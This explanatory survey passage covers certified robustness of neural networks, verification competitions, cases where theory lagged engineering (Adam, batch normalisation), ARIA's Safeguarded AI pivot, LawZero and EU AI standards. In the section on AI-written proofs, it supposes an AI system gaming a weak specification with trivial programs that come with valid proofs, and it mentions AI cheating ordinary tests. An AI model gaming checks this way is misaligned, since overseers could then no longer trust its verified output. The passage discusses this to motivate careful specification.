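Current methods usually mix the two approximations. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first train a "teacher" network adversarially. They then train a "student" of the same design to give altered pictures the same probabilities that the teacher gives the originals. A second part of the student's loss, computed from interval bounds, favours weights that keep the ranges narrow. Because this mixture does not itself guarantee robustness, a verifier checks the finished network picture by picture.

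The table gives three measures for each network. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures the network classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share it still gets right under AutoAttack, and certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier proves that no allowed alteration produces a wrong answer. The TinyImageNet figures are lower throughout because that dataset has 200 categories.

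| Pictures and allowed change | Network | Standard | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | About 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | About 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | About 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Student | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

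The true robust share lies between the attacked and certified figures, which are 3.3 percentage points apart for the student on CIFAR-10 at two levels. The teacher's true figure could be anything up to 72.4%, so it might be more robust than the student or much less. The student's narrower range comes with lower standard accuracy, by 9.5 points at two levels and almost 20 at eight, where it classifies little more than half of unaltered pictures correctly.

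The teachers' figure of "about 0" is based on only ten pictures per teacher, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds. At 95% confidence, ten failures in ten attempts are still compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. A timeout also doesn't show that a picture is vulnerable.

In one setting, the figures show that the student network is more robust than the teacher. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 of the full brightness range, the verifier certified that the student classifies at least 93.98% of digits correctly. Attacks reduced the teacher's accuracy to 93.83%, so its worst-case accuracy can be no higher than that. The guaranteed gap is small, at 15 digits in 10,000.

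The student is a large improvement on plain interval training at two levels on CIFAR-10, where it certifies 65.1% of images rather than 56.0%, and on TinyImageNet, where it certifies 28.2% rather than 19.8%. At eight levels, it adds only about half a point to plain interval training's 35.3%. SortNet, a network with a specialised design, does better there, with 40.4%. Researchers have also tried training on tighter bounds than intervals, but the resulting networks were worse, possibly because tighter bounds change too abruptly during training.

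Another experiment by Melis and colleagues shows that a network can have higher standard accuracy than another and still be much less robust. They trained a student network to copy a teacher using only unaltered pictures. At eight levels, the student had higher standard accuracy than the teacher (81.3% compared with 79.0%), but its accuracy under attack was only 0.5%, compared with the teacher's 42.5%.

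### Randomised smoothing

Interval methods have to follow every calculation inside a network, which takes more and more computation as networks grow. Randomised smoothing avoids this by using only the network's outputs. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every value in each copy, uses the network to label them all, and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the original network.

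It works because a small change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading label's share of the vote is at least pA, and the runner-up's share is at most pB, then the label cannot change within the radius

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area under it to the left. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so r = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. At that distance, the leading label's share could in the worst case fall to 50% and the runner-up's rise to 50%, and beyond it the runner-up might win.

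This radius limits the total change to a picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all its values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 allows one value to change by 0.64, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture to change by about 0.012 each, roughly three of the 255 levels. ImageNet pictures typically have 150,528 values, so the same radius allows a change of only 0.4 of a level per value when every value changes equally.

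The shares pA and pB are estimated from a sample, so the certificate holds with high probability, not certainty. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the rule of three gives a lower bound of 99.7% for that label's true share, and the radius is about 1.37 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is about 2.01, an increase of less than half for a hundred times as many copies. More noise enlarges the radius for given values of pA and pB, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise.

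*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on ImageNet. With σ = 0.5, the strongest earlier smoothing method in the comparison has a certified accuracy of 50.3% at radius 0.5, 39.1% at radius 1 and 22.4% at radius 2. Even on unaltered images, it is right only 68.1% of the time. A radius of 1 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture changes each colour value by about two-thirds of one level on the 0–255 scale, so these guarantees cover very faint changes.

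Their own method does slightly better, with 53.9%, 41.1% and 24.8% at the same radii. Dhar and colleagues also derive a certificate from a limit on how much their network can magnify a change. They state that each block of the network at most doubles the distance between two inputs, and that a stack of blocks has the same limit. In general, two such blocks could quadruple the distance, so the claim about the stack needs a special argument. The earlier method's figures are a safer guide to what smoothing can do.

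Smoothing works on much larger networks than interval methods can handle, but it requires running the network many times for each answer. That is practical for an image classifier but would make a commercial chatbot extremely slow and expensive. Adding random noise also makes sense for brightness values in a way that it doesn't for words.

### The 2025 verification competition

Researchers who build verifiers have compared them in an annual competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered that year and one withdrew. The other seven ran their tools on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks, using rented computers of equal cost. Each benchmark instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool earns ten points for proving the property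 or finding a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, or 95.4%. It proved the network safe in 1,493 of these and found a counterexample in the other 1,082. The total depends heavily on one benchmark of tiny networks, safeNLP, which supplies 40% of the instances.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Solved by the winner |
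|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP: sorting sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu: collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet: pictures in 200 categories | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100: pictures in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| Vision transformers: CIFAR-10 pictures | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |
| VGGNet16: ImageNet pictures | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

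Verifiers have improved. When researchers first attempted the ACAS Xu properties, some took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Scores on images are lower partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and vision transformer benchmarks, filtered out instances that a simpler method could already prove.

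The number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network, is only a rough guide to how hard the network is to verify. VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its properties allow changes to only a single pixel, which makes them easier to prove. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, and their designers had simplified them to two or three layers to make verification easier, but the winner still left more than a third of their instances unsolved. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to verify language models, nearly all of which are much larger transformers.

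OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGGNet16. The leading American companies no longer publish the sizes of their best models, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, has about a trillion, more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. Faster computers alone are unlikely to close this gap because the number of cases can grow so quickly.

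It is also hard to define which alterations to a sentence a proof should cover. The safeNLP benchmark uses a language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small classifier uses them to sort the sentences, for example to recognise medical questions. To define the allowed alterations, the benchmark's designers rewrote each sentence in several ways, converted the new versions into numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A proof covers every point in the box, but another rewording might fall outside it. Some points inside may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample there may be harmless. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers.

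Sampling and proof can be compared directly on the same benchmark. SobolBox, an entry from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples many points in each box, searches more closely around the extremes, and can report a property as safe without proving it. It found counterexamples for 215 of the 1,080 instances, whereas α,β-CROWN found them for 647. The organisers marked 403 of SobolBox's answers wrong under one of the competition's two scoring rules.

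Tools designed to produce proofs also made mistakes. In one benchmark, the designers had hidden a counterexample in each of the 50 instances. The winner found all 50, but NeuralSAT, the runner-up overall, labelled 12 of the instances safe, and another tool, CORA, labelled 18 safe. Some counterexamples also worked on one computer but not on another because of rounding differences, so the organisers scored everything both strictly and with a small tolerance. This changed the result on CIFAR-100, where NNV came first under strict scoring with 190 claimed proofs, but the tolerant rule counted 19 of them as wrong. Kaulen and colleagues eventually want every tool to provide a proof that others can check whenever it labels an instance safe.

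### Certificates for wrong answers

A certificate is the distance to the nearest picture that gets a different label. Cullen and colleagues object to a common description of it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because the current label may already be wrong. If a classifier called every CIFAR-10 picture a frog, each picture would have a certificate of unlimited size, but only 10% of the labels would be right.

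An attacker can exploit this. Suppose a classifier labels a picture correctly, and that label cannot change within a distance of 0.3. An attacker alters the picture by 0.5 and obtains a wrong label. The company that runs the classifier sees only the altered picture, which may have its own certificate with a radius of up to 0.2. That certificate would be mathematically valid, but it would guarantee only that the wrong label stays the same within that radius.

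Certified accuracy in published benchmarks does not have this problem, because researchers know the correct labels and count only certified answers that are right. The problem arises after release, when nobody knows the right label in advance. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is then the only reliable signal. A hospital could, for instance, send every scan without a certificate to a second doctor, but it could not safely skip the usual checks on the others. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where adversarial examples cannot be, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted people.

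A certificate also covers only the kind of alteration it is defined for. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees leaves it easy to recognise but changes many pixel values by far more than eight levels, so a certificate limited to eight levels per pixel does not cover it. A certificate that limits the total change to a picture gives only weak protection against small changes to every pixel, as the ImageNet arithmetic above shows. A certificate for small changes to a picture gives no protection against tampering with the training data or theft of the model. Many certified radii are also so small that some alterations just outside them are invisible.

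Cullen and colleagues consider two defenses of certification research. The first is that incomplete protection is still protection, since a certificate rules out a whole family of attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet. The second is that this is basic research for specialists, which others can make usable and explain later. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection has value, but fear that customers who see the word "guarantee" will neglect other precautions, especially if they cannot assess the conditions attached to it.

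A correct mathematical certificate of robustness remains true, whereas a defence that has survived every known attack may fail against a new one. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) make this case for formal guarantees in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, but concede that most existing certificates are too cautious. Because earlier theoretical work had shown that certification is inherently difficult without assumptions about the data, they use an already trained network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and assume that the lists for each category form a roughly bell-shaped cluster. This gives larger certificates, but users have to accept the additional assumption. They prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the data depart from it.

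The second reply is weaker, because the misunderstanding Cullen and colleagues describe can arise as soon as a company advertises a certified product. Publishing the allowed alteration next to the certified accuracy would remove much of that risk. For example, the claim "Certified for 65% of test pictures, against changes of up to two levels per colour value" is accurate, and few customers would mistake it for a claim of general security.

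### Who did the work

University researchers have worked on both testing and proof, and company researchers have also worked on proof. Madry's university group set the standard for adversarial training. In 2018, Sven Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind showed that simple interval bounds could be used to train networks with useful robustness guarantees, and a group at ETH Zurich developed a closely related method the same year. At Columbia University, Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues derived an early form of randomised smoothing from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University then proved that the same kind of noise guarantees robustness within a much larger radius.

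More recent work on certification comes mostly from universities and public institutes. Melis and colleagues are at Queen's University Belfast, and Emmanouilidis and colleagues are at Johns Hopkins and the University of Pennsylvania. Cullen's group is drawn from the University of Melbourne and an Australian defence research organisation. Universities lead six of the seven tools ranked in the 2025 competition, and the French public research institute CEA-List leads the other. American military agencies and American and German science funders supported the organisers' research, while CEA-List and the software company MathWorks paid for the computing.

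Companies do take part when they need such evidence for their own products. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, contributed a benchmark of networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last, because aviation authorities must approve such software before it is used in flight. The networks have at most 262,000 parameters. Six of the seven tools solved all 62 instances, finding 39 proofs and 23 counterexamples.

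## When engineering runs ahead of theory

Companies had been building products on neural networks for years when Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, told a leading machine-learning conference in December 2017 that the field had become "alchemy". Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, fought back against the remark, according to Synced (2017). They disagreed about how much it matters that people can build systems faster than anyone can explain them. Both men worked in industry, so the dispute was not between companies and universities.

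### The alchemy dispute

Rahimi was accepting an award for an older paper he had written with Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley. He argued that machine-learning researchers rely on methods that work for reasons nobody understands. He thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing, but that systems that affect people's health or public debate should rest on methods researchers understand. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained that by "rigor" he and Rahimi mainly meant better experiments rather than more theorems, and that they were not asking anyone to slow down.

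In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also argued that a field which insists on theory will throw away methods that work, as machine-learning researchers did when they abandoned neural networks for more than ten years.

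LeCun's history is selective. Radio did come before information theory, as he says, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations had predicted radio waves about twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced any. Alan Turing described a universal computer in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) makes a less reassuring comparison, to cryptography before Claude Shannon and the inventors of public-key encryption gave it a theory. People trusted many of those early ciphers until somebody broke them.

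His point about neural networks is much stronger, but it supports a narrower conclusion than he drew: a lack of theory is a bad reason to stop studying a method. That lack may still justify not using the method to control a power station.

Rahimi's second premise is also too strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained how it works, and trials can show that a drug is acceptably safe without revealing its mechanism. Testing can replace understanding except where failures are rare and irreversible, and a missing theory does the most harm in those cases. Whether Rahimi's first premise is true, and how much it matters, depends on the method.

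### Adam and its faulty proof

Plain gradient descent lowers a network's loss by moving each weight against the slope of the loss, and further where the slope is steeper. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2015, also divides each move by the typical size of that weight's recent slopes, so weights with small slopes still change by a useful amount. Their paper, which has nearly 250,000 citations, included a proof that on convex (bowl-shaped) problems, Adam's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice of weights.

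*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) showed that the proof of Adam's convergence was wrong. Its counterexample has a single weight, x, which must stay between −1 and 1. In one version, the loss is 3x on the first step and −x on each of the next two, and then the pattern repeats. The three losses add up to x, so the best choice is x = −1. Plain gradient descent finds it because its moves over a cycle add up to −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 times the learning rate, which scales each step.

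Adam keeps a running average v of the squared slopes. With its momentum switched off and a memory setting β₂ of 0.1, the rule for a slope g is

new v = 0.1 × old v + 0.9 × g², followed by a move of −g/√v times the learning rate.

The table shows the moves once v has settled into a repeating pattern. The last column is for AMSGrad, the fix Reddi and his co-authors proposed, which divides by the largest v so far.

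| Step | Slope | v | Adam's move | AMSGrad's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8.21 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.72 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.07 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| Whole cycle | | | +0.68 | −0.35 |

Adam drifts to +1, the worst choice. The steep slope raises v just when Adam divides by it, and v has mostly fallen back by the time the two shallow slopes arrive. Kingma and Ba assumed in their proof that the effective step size never grows, which is false for Adam.

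The repaired method, AMSGrad, also had a mistake in its convergence proof. Tran and Le (2019) found the mistake and supplied a new proof in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*. The new proof covers convex problems, but training a neural network is a non-convex problem. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) shows that on non-convex problems, even AMSGrad can settle at a point where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby.

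Engineers kept using Adam. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, say it still appears more widely used than AMSGrad, despite AMSGrad's better guarantees. They extend the counterexample to every fixed setting of Adam's two memory parameters, including those used for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. They also extend it to newer methods such as AdamW and Muon.

Adam's failure to converge is less serious than it sounds, so LeCun's side has the stronger argument here. Heilman and Mohanty choose the problem after fixing Adam's settings, but other researchers have shown that if the problem is fixed first, suitable settings make Adam converge. By Heilman and Mohanty's formulas, Adam with GPT-3's memory settings moves the wrong way on their three-step problem only if the steep slope is between 2 and about 2.003, and the mistake then adds less than 0.002 to the loss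 per step. Engineers also watch the loss throughout training, so they would notice if it stopped falling.

One of Rahimi's examples of fragile training was also weaker than it looked. Adam had failed after a small change in how a computer rounded numbers. Recht later explained that the change had rounded β₂ from 0.999 to 1, which kept v at zero and made Adam divide by zero. He conceded that this was an ordinary software bug, but stood by two other examples in which just adding numbers in a different order led training to a very different solution.

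### Batch normalisation and its wrong explanation

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation at Google in 2015. During training, a network processes examples in batches. For each unit, the method subtracts the average of the unit's values across the batch and divides by their standard deviation, so values of 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The network then applies a learned scale and shift. Networks with this step train much faster, and by 2018 most deep learning models used it.

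Ioffe and Szegedy argued that each layer has to learn from the outputs of earlier layers, which keep changing during training, a problem they called "internal covariate shift". They said batch normalization steadies these outputs. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) describes this as the most widespread explanation of why the method works, but repeats an objection by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt that nobody had rigorously shown the explanation to be correct.

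In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, including Aleksander Madry, tested whether batch normalisation helps training by keeping each layer's inputs steady. They trained three versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-10: one without normalisation, one with batch normalisation, and one with random noise added after each batch normalisation step. The mean and spread of the noise kept changing, which made the layers' inputs less steady than in the network without normalisation. If steadier inputs were the cause, the noisy network should have trained badly, but it trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation. It also trained better than the network without normalisation, which could not learn at all when given the same noise.

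Another kind of steadiness might have mattered, so the team also measured how much each layer's gradients changed when earlier layers were updated. This measure is closer to the task of training. Batch normalisation didn't reduce the change, and often increased it.

They propose instead that the method makes the loss smoother. In their measurements, slopes stayed accurate over longer steps, by a factor of nearly a hundred early in training, so a network could take large steps safely. They proved a version of this under certain conditions. Other kinds of normalisation made the loss similarly smooth and training similarly fast, even though they made the layers' inputs less steady than no normalisation did.

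The evidence against the old explanation is stronger than the evidence for the new one. The team tested the old explanation by disturbing the supposed cause and found almost no effect. For the new one, they mostly observed that smoothness accompanied faster training, and something else could have caused both. Still, this is the sort of simple experiment that Rahimi and Recht had asked for, and it needed neither a large model nor a company's data. The three-year delay did little visible harm, because anyone could see whether a network trained faster without knowing why. An engineer who was similarly mistaken about why a safety technique works might not discover the mistake until the technique failed.

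### A theory that engineers could use

Before training a network, developers must choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. They can try dozens of combinations on a small network, but training a very large one may cost too much to repeat. The best settings for a small network often fail on a large one. In one test with simple image classifiers, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten as the networks' width, the number of units in a layer, grew from 256 to 8,192.

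*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem by analogy with adding random numbers. The sum of n independent numbers with average 0 and standard deviation 1 typically has a size of about √n. Suppose someone multiplies the sum by a constant c and finds by trial that c = 0.2 works best for 100 numbers. With 10,000 numbers the sum is typically ten times larger, so c should be 0.02. The person should have tuned c × √n instead, because its best value is 2 in both cases and can be reused.

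Networks need several such corrections, and maximal update parametrisation supplies them. After one ordinary training step, part of a simple network's output is a sum of n squared weights, so it grows in proportion to the width n. Dividing the relevant learning rate by n cancels the growth. The full recipe for a network trained with Adam is short:

1. Choose a narrow version of the network and find its best settings by trial and error.
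2. Widen it, say by a factor of 32. Divide the learning rates of the hidden and output layers by 32, and leave that of the input layer alone.
3. Start the output weights with a variance 1,024 times smaller (32²), where the usual rule would make it 32 times smaller.
4. In a transformer, also change how attention scores shrink as the network widens. Then copy the other settings and train once.

The team tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion, about 170 times larger. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. Other details of the two large models may have differed, so this was not a controlled comparison. The theory covers changes in width. Support for copying settings across changes in depth, batch size and length of training comes only from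 experiments on transformers. The method does not transfer settings that stop a model from memorising its data, such as weight decay.

*Tensor Programs V* presents its result as the first major practical payoff of the theory in earlier papers in its series. Most of the researchers who wrote it worked at Microsoft or OpenAI, including Jakub Pachocki, who later became OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies had reason to want the result because it saved them money. The result doesn't show whether the finished model is safe, and this kind of theory can widen engineering's lead by making large models cheaper to develop.

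Most deep learning theory is harder to use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) surveys it as a family of partly overlapping explanations, each with its own assumptions. One well-developed theory explains why very wide networks reach a low training loss, but it describes a regime where their internal features barely change, and learning useful features is much of what real networks do. Some upper bounds on a network's error on new data are valid but too loose to be informative. Scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training data, summarise measurements but do not fully explain what causes them. A developer cannot yet calculate from a training plan whether the resulting chatbot will flatter its users.

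More theory would not necessarily help. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, a forum post by a researcher in the field, criticises "elegance traps", in which people keep generalising a promising programme long after it has stopped producing ideas others can use. It also notes that some great discoveries came from people who followed their sense of elegance for years while others doubted them. Funders have to tell these cases apart early, and they have less time to do so in AI than in most fields.

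### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British agency ARIA has already had to rewrite a foundational programme because companies moved faster than it had planned for. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original thesis. He wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let an autonomous agent act only when there was a proof that the risk stayed below an agreed limit. Each of the programme's three parts was meant to answer an objection:

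- People said nobody could formally specify safety in the real world. The first part would build a language for models and specifications, and a checker for proofs.
- People said that training AI to satisfy such specifications would cost too much to compete. For the second part, ARIA set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to do the machine learning.
- People said that nobody would use the result. The third part would try it on problems such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials.

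Dalrymple also hoped to change how governments and companies saw their choices. In his simplified model, they would see no point in cooperating if they thought the safe route would take 30 years and yield 3% of the profit of unrestricted AI. If a successful demonstration persuaded them that the safe route would take 13 years and yield 6%, committing to it could become rational for all of them. The figures were assumptions, but they show how much the plan depended on how long the safe route would take.

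ARIA looked for the machine-learning organisation in two phases. In the first, it offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared full proposals. It issued the call for the second phase, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), on 25 June 2025, but cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed.

Dalrymple described the decision in ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements were consistent with this. He now expected ordinary commercial models to soon have many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to produce, and thought he would probably not select any team. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed on a call. A grant panel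 could hardly have moved so quickly, but here, as in a company, a few managers could end a line of research.

The agency gives two further reasons. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main web page, says the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available had proved false. A gatekeeper does little good if people can download an equally powerful model and run it without one.

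Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. ARIA moved the cancelled strand's money, about 30% of the £59 million total budget, into tools.

| | 2024 thesis | May 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Prove that an AI agent stays within agreed limits | Help AI agents produce software and other systems that come with proofs |
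| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | No separate strand |
| First applications | Electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials, mobile networks | Cybersecurity |
| Route to wider safety | Agreement to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Stronger defences for critical systems |

The theoretical work continues under existing contracts. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on tooling lists 22 such projects, mostly at universities. ARIA dropped the planned second round of applications in physical systems but let current projects finish. Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall to protect links between power stations, water systems and air traffic control that now run over the internet. In 2026 ARIA invited teams to build verified components for security, and other teams to attack them.

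Moving the money was probably sensible, since £18 million is very little compared with what companies spend on general-purpose models. The new plan aims lower at first. A firewall that has been proved correct protects the systems behind it, but the proof doesn't establish what an AI agent will do. Ammann still wants to reach systems that contain neural networks, such as an automatic controller for a power grid, but the programme ends in 2027. It also now relies on models from the companies it was trying to get ahead of. Ammann says it is an open question whether those models will stay reliable and steerable enough for the work.

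### LawZero's race against time

Critics raise the same objection about timing against LawZero, founded by Yoshua Bengio, who had also been the scientific director of ARIA's programme. In an April 2026 interview with Bengio, Wiblin raised the concern that his Scientist AI might come too late to matter, because leading models improve quickly and are expensive to match. Training a predictor at that scale would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised $35 million.

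Bengio replied that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable to him, that nobody knows which approach will work, and that it would be foolish to put all the money into patching current systems. To save time, he plans for LawZero to keep transformers, existing training methods and most of the usual data, and to change mainly the training goal and the data labels. LawZero will train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It will also retrain existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantee. Because the predictor would start as a guardrail, LawZero would not need to replace other companies' agents.

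This is a good argument for funding the attempt, but it doesn't show that the work will finish in time. For example, the retrained models could be ready soon only by giving up what makes the project distinctive. Bengio thinks companies could afford to try his approach but don't because each is preoccupied with keeping up with its competitors. He also admitted that he had not yet published the mathematics when the companies were deciding whether to try it.

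His most urgent request was that companies stop using untrusted AI systems to design the next generation. ARIA's new plan also gives important work to untrusted systems, but their output must be something a simple program can check.

### Proofs written by AI

AI systems may speed up theoretical work as well. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to support many AI agents working in parallel on proofs that may be thousands of times larger than any so far.

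Adam's history shows why automatic checking matters. A false step survived in a famous paper for about three years, and the proof of the repair also had a mistake, although human experts wrote and read both. A proof checker would have rejected the false step at once. In proofs on the scale ARIA has in mind, human readers would miss far more. Dalrymple adds that a checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than ordinary tests, because a program can pass the tests and still be wrong on every input the tests don't cover.

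The checker cannot verify that the specification captures what the engineer wants. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list of numbers, with a proof that the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. If the engineer adds that the output must be as long as the input, the system can return a list of zeros. The engineer must also require that every number appears in the output exactly as often as in the input. Each faulty program would come with a valid proof, and a system under pressure to produce proofs is likely to find the easy ones. Mathematicians face the same problem on a smaller scale, since somebody must confirm that a theorem written in Lean matches the claim in the paper.

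Sorting takes one more line to specify correctly. A firewall is harder, because someone has to decide which connections are legitimate, and the people who know may work in different departments and never have written it down. AI can draft a specification and look for odd cases that the draft permits, and ARIA is funding tools for this. But no program can check the draft against what people intend, because that exists only in their heads. Some choices are not technical, such as how much risk of a blackout is acceptable and who should have a say. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to audit.

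The time spent on specification limits how much AI can speed up the work. If a team spends 180 days on a proof and 20 on its specification, an AI system that finds the proof in a day cuts the project from 200 days to 21. Making the system a thousand times faster would save less than one more day.

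## How research results become technical standards

When every company in an industry has to meet the same requirement, it is usually written down as a technical standard, in a form that all of them can test. Most standards are voluntary, but some are nearly compulsory because a law refers to them. The European Union is relying on such standards to fill in the details of its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose.

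### From a finding to a legal duty

A research result usually passes through six steps before a regulator can hold a company to it.

1. Definition. Researchers turn a loose idea, such as privacy or robustness, into a precise one.
2. Measurement. They work out how to test a real system against the definition, so that two laboratories testing the same system get the same answer.
3. Committee draft. Experts write requirements based on the definition and the test.
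4. Vote. Outsiders comment on the draft, and national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, vote on it.
5. Reference in law. A government gives the standard legal force by pointing to it.
6. Audit. Somebody checks a particular product or company against the standard.

For the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, first asks for standards from CEN and CENELEC, private organisations that bring together the national standards bodies. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Seven Commission officials observe its work but do not draft or vote. When a standard is ready, the Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities assume it complies with the matching part of the law. A company can choose not to follow the standard,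 but it must then demonstrate its compliance itself.

The final audit is often less independent than it sounds. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, points out that most providers of high-risk systems can assess themselves. High-risk systems are those used in areas such as education, employment, the courts and critical infrastructure.

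### Process and performance

A performance standard sets a result that a product must achieve, while a process standard sets steps that its maker must follow. For a classifier that reads hospital scans, a performance standard might require a certified accuracy of at least 60% against changes of up to two brightness levels. A process standard might require the manufacturer to list the alterations that are likely in practice, choose a test for them, record the results and name someone to act on them. A manufacturer could follow all of these steps and still sell a classifier that is easy to fool.

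Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the usual focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, gave the example of biased data. A standard may list steps for finding and reducing the bias, and a company can complete them all while the harm remains.

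Performance standards are harder to satisfy with documentation alone, but the choice of measure can determine which systems pass. On CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues' student network has higher certified accuracy than their teacher network, but the teacher classifies more images correctly under attack. For changes of up to two brightness levels, a robustness standard that required 60% certified accuracy would admit only the student, while one that required 70% accuracy under attack would admit only the teacher.

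A performance standard also needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on the use. An error rate that is acceptable for sorting holiday photographs would be too high for screening job applicants. A standard that covers every high-risk use can hardly set one threshold for all of them, which is a fair reason for committees to prefer process requirements.

The first AI Act standard, EN 18286, is a process standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems. There was little choice about this, since Article 17 of the Act requires such a system. Under the Commission's checklist, the other standards should have reproducible tests, wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements on the product instead of on the company's competence or resources. The checklist will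 be harder to apply to robustness than it was to quality management.

### Differential privacy

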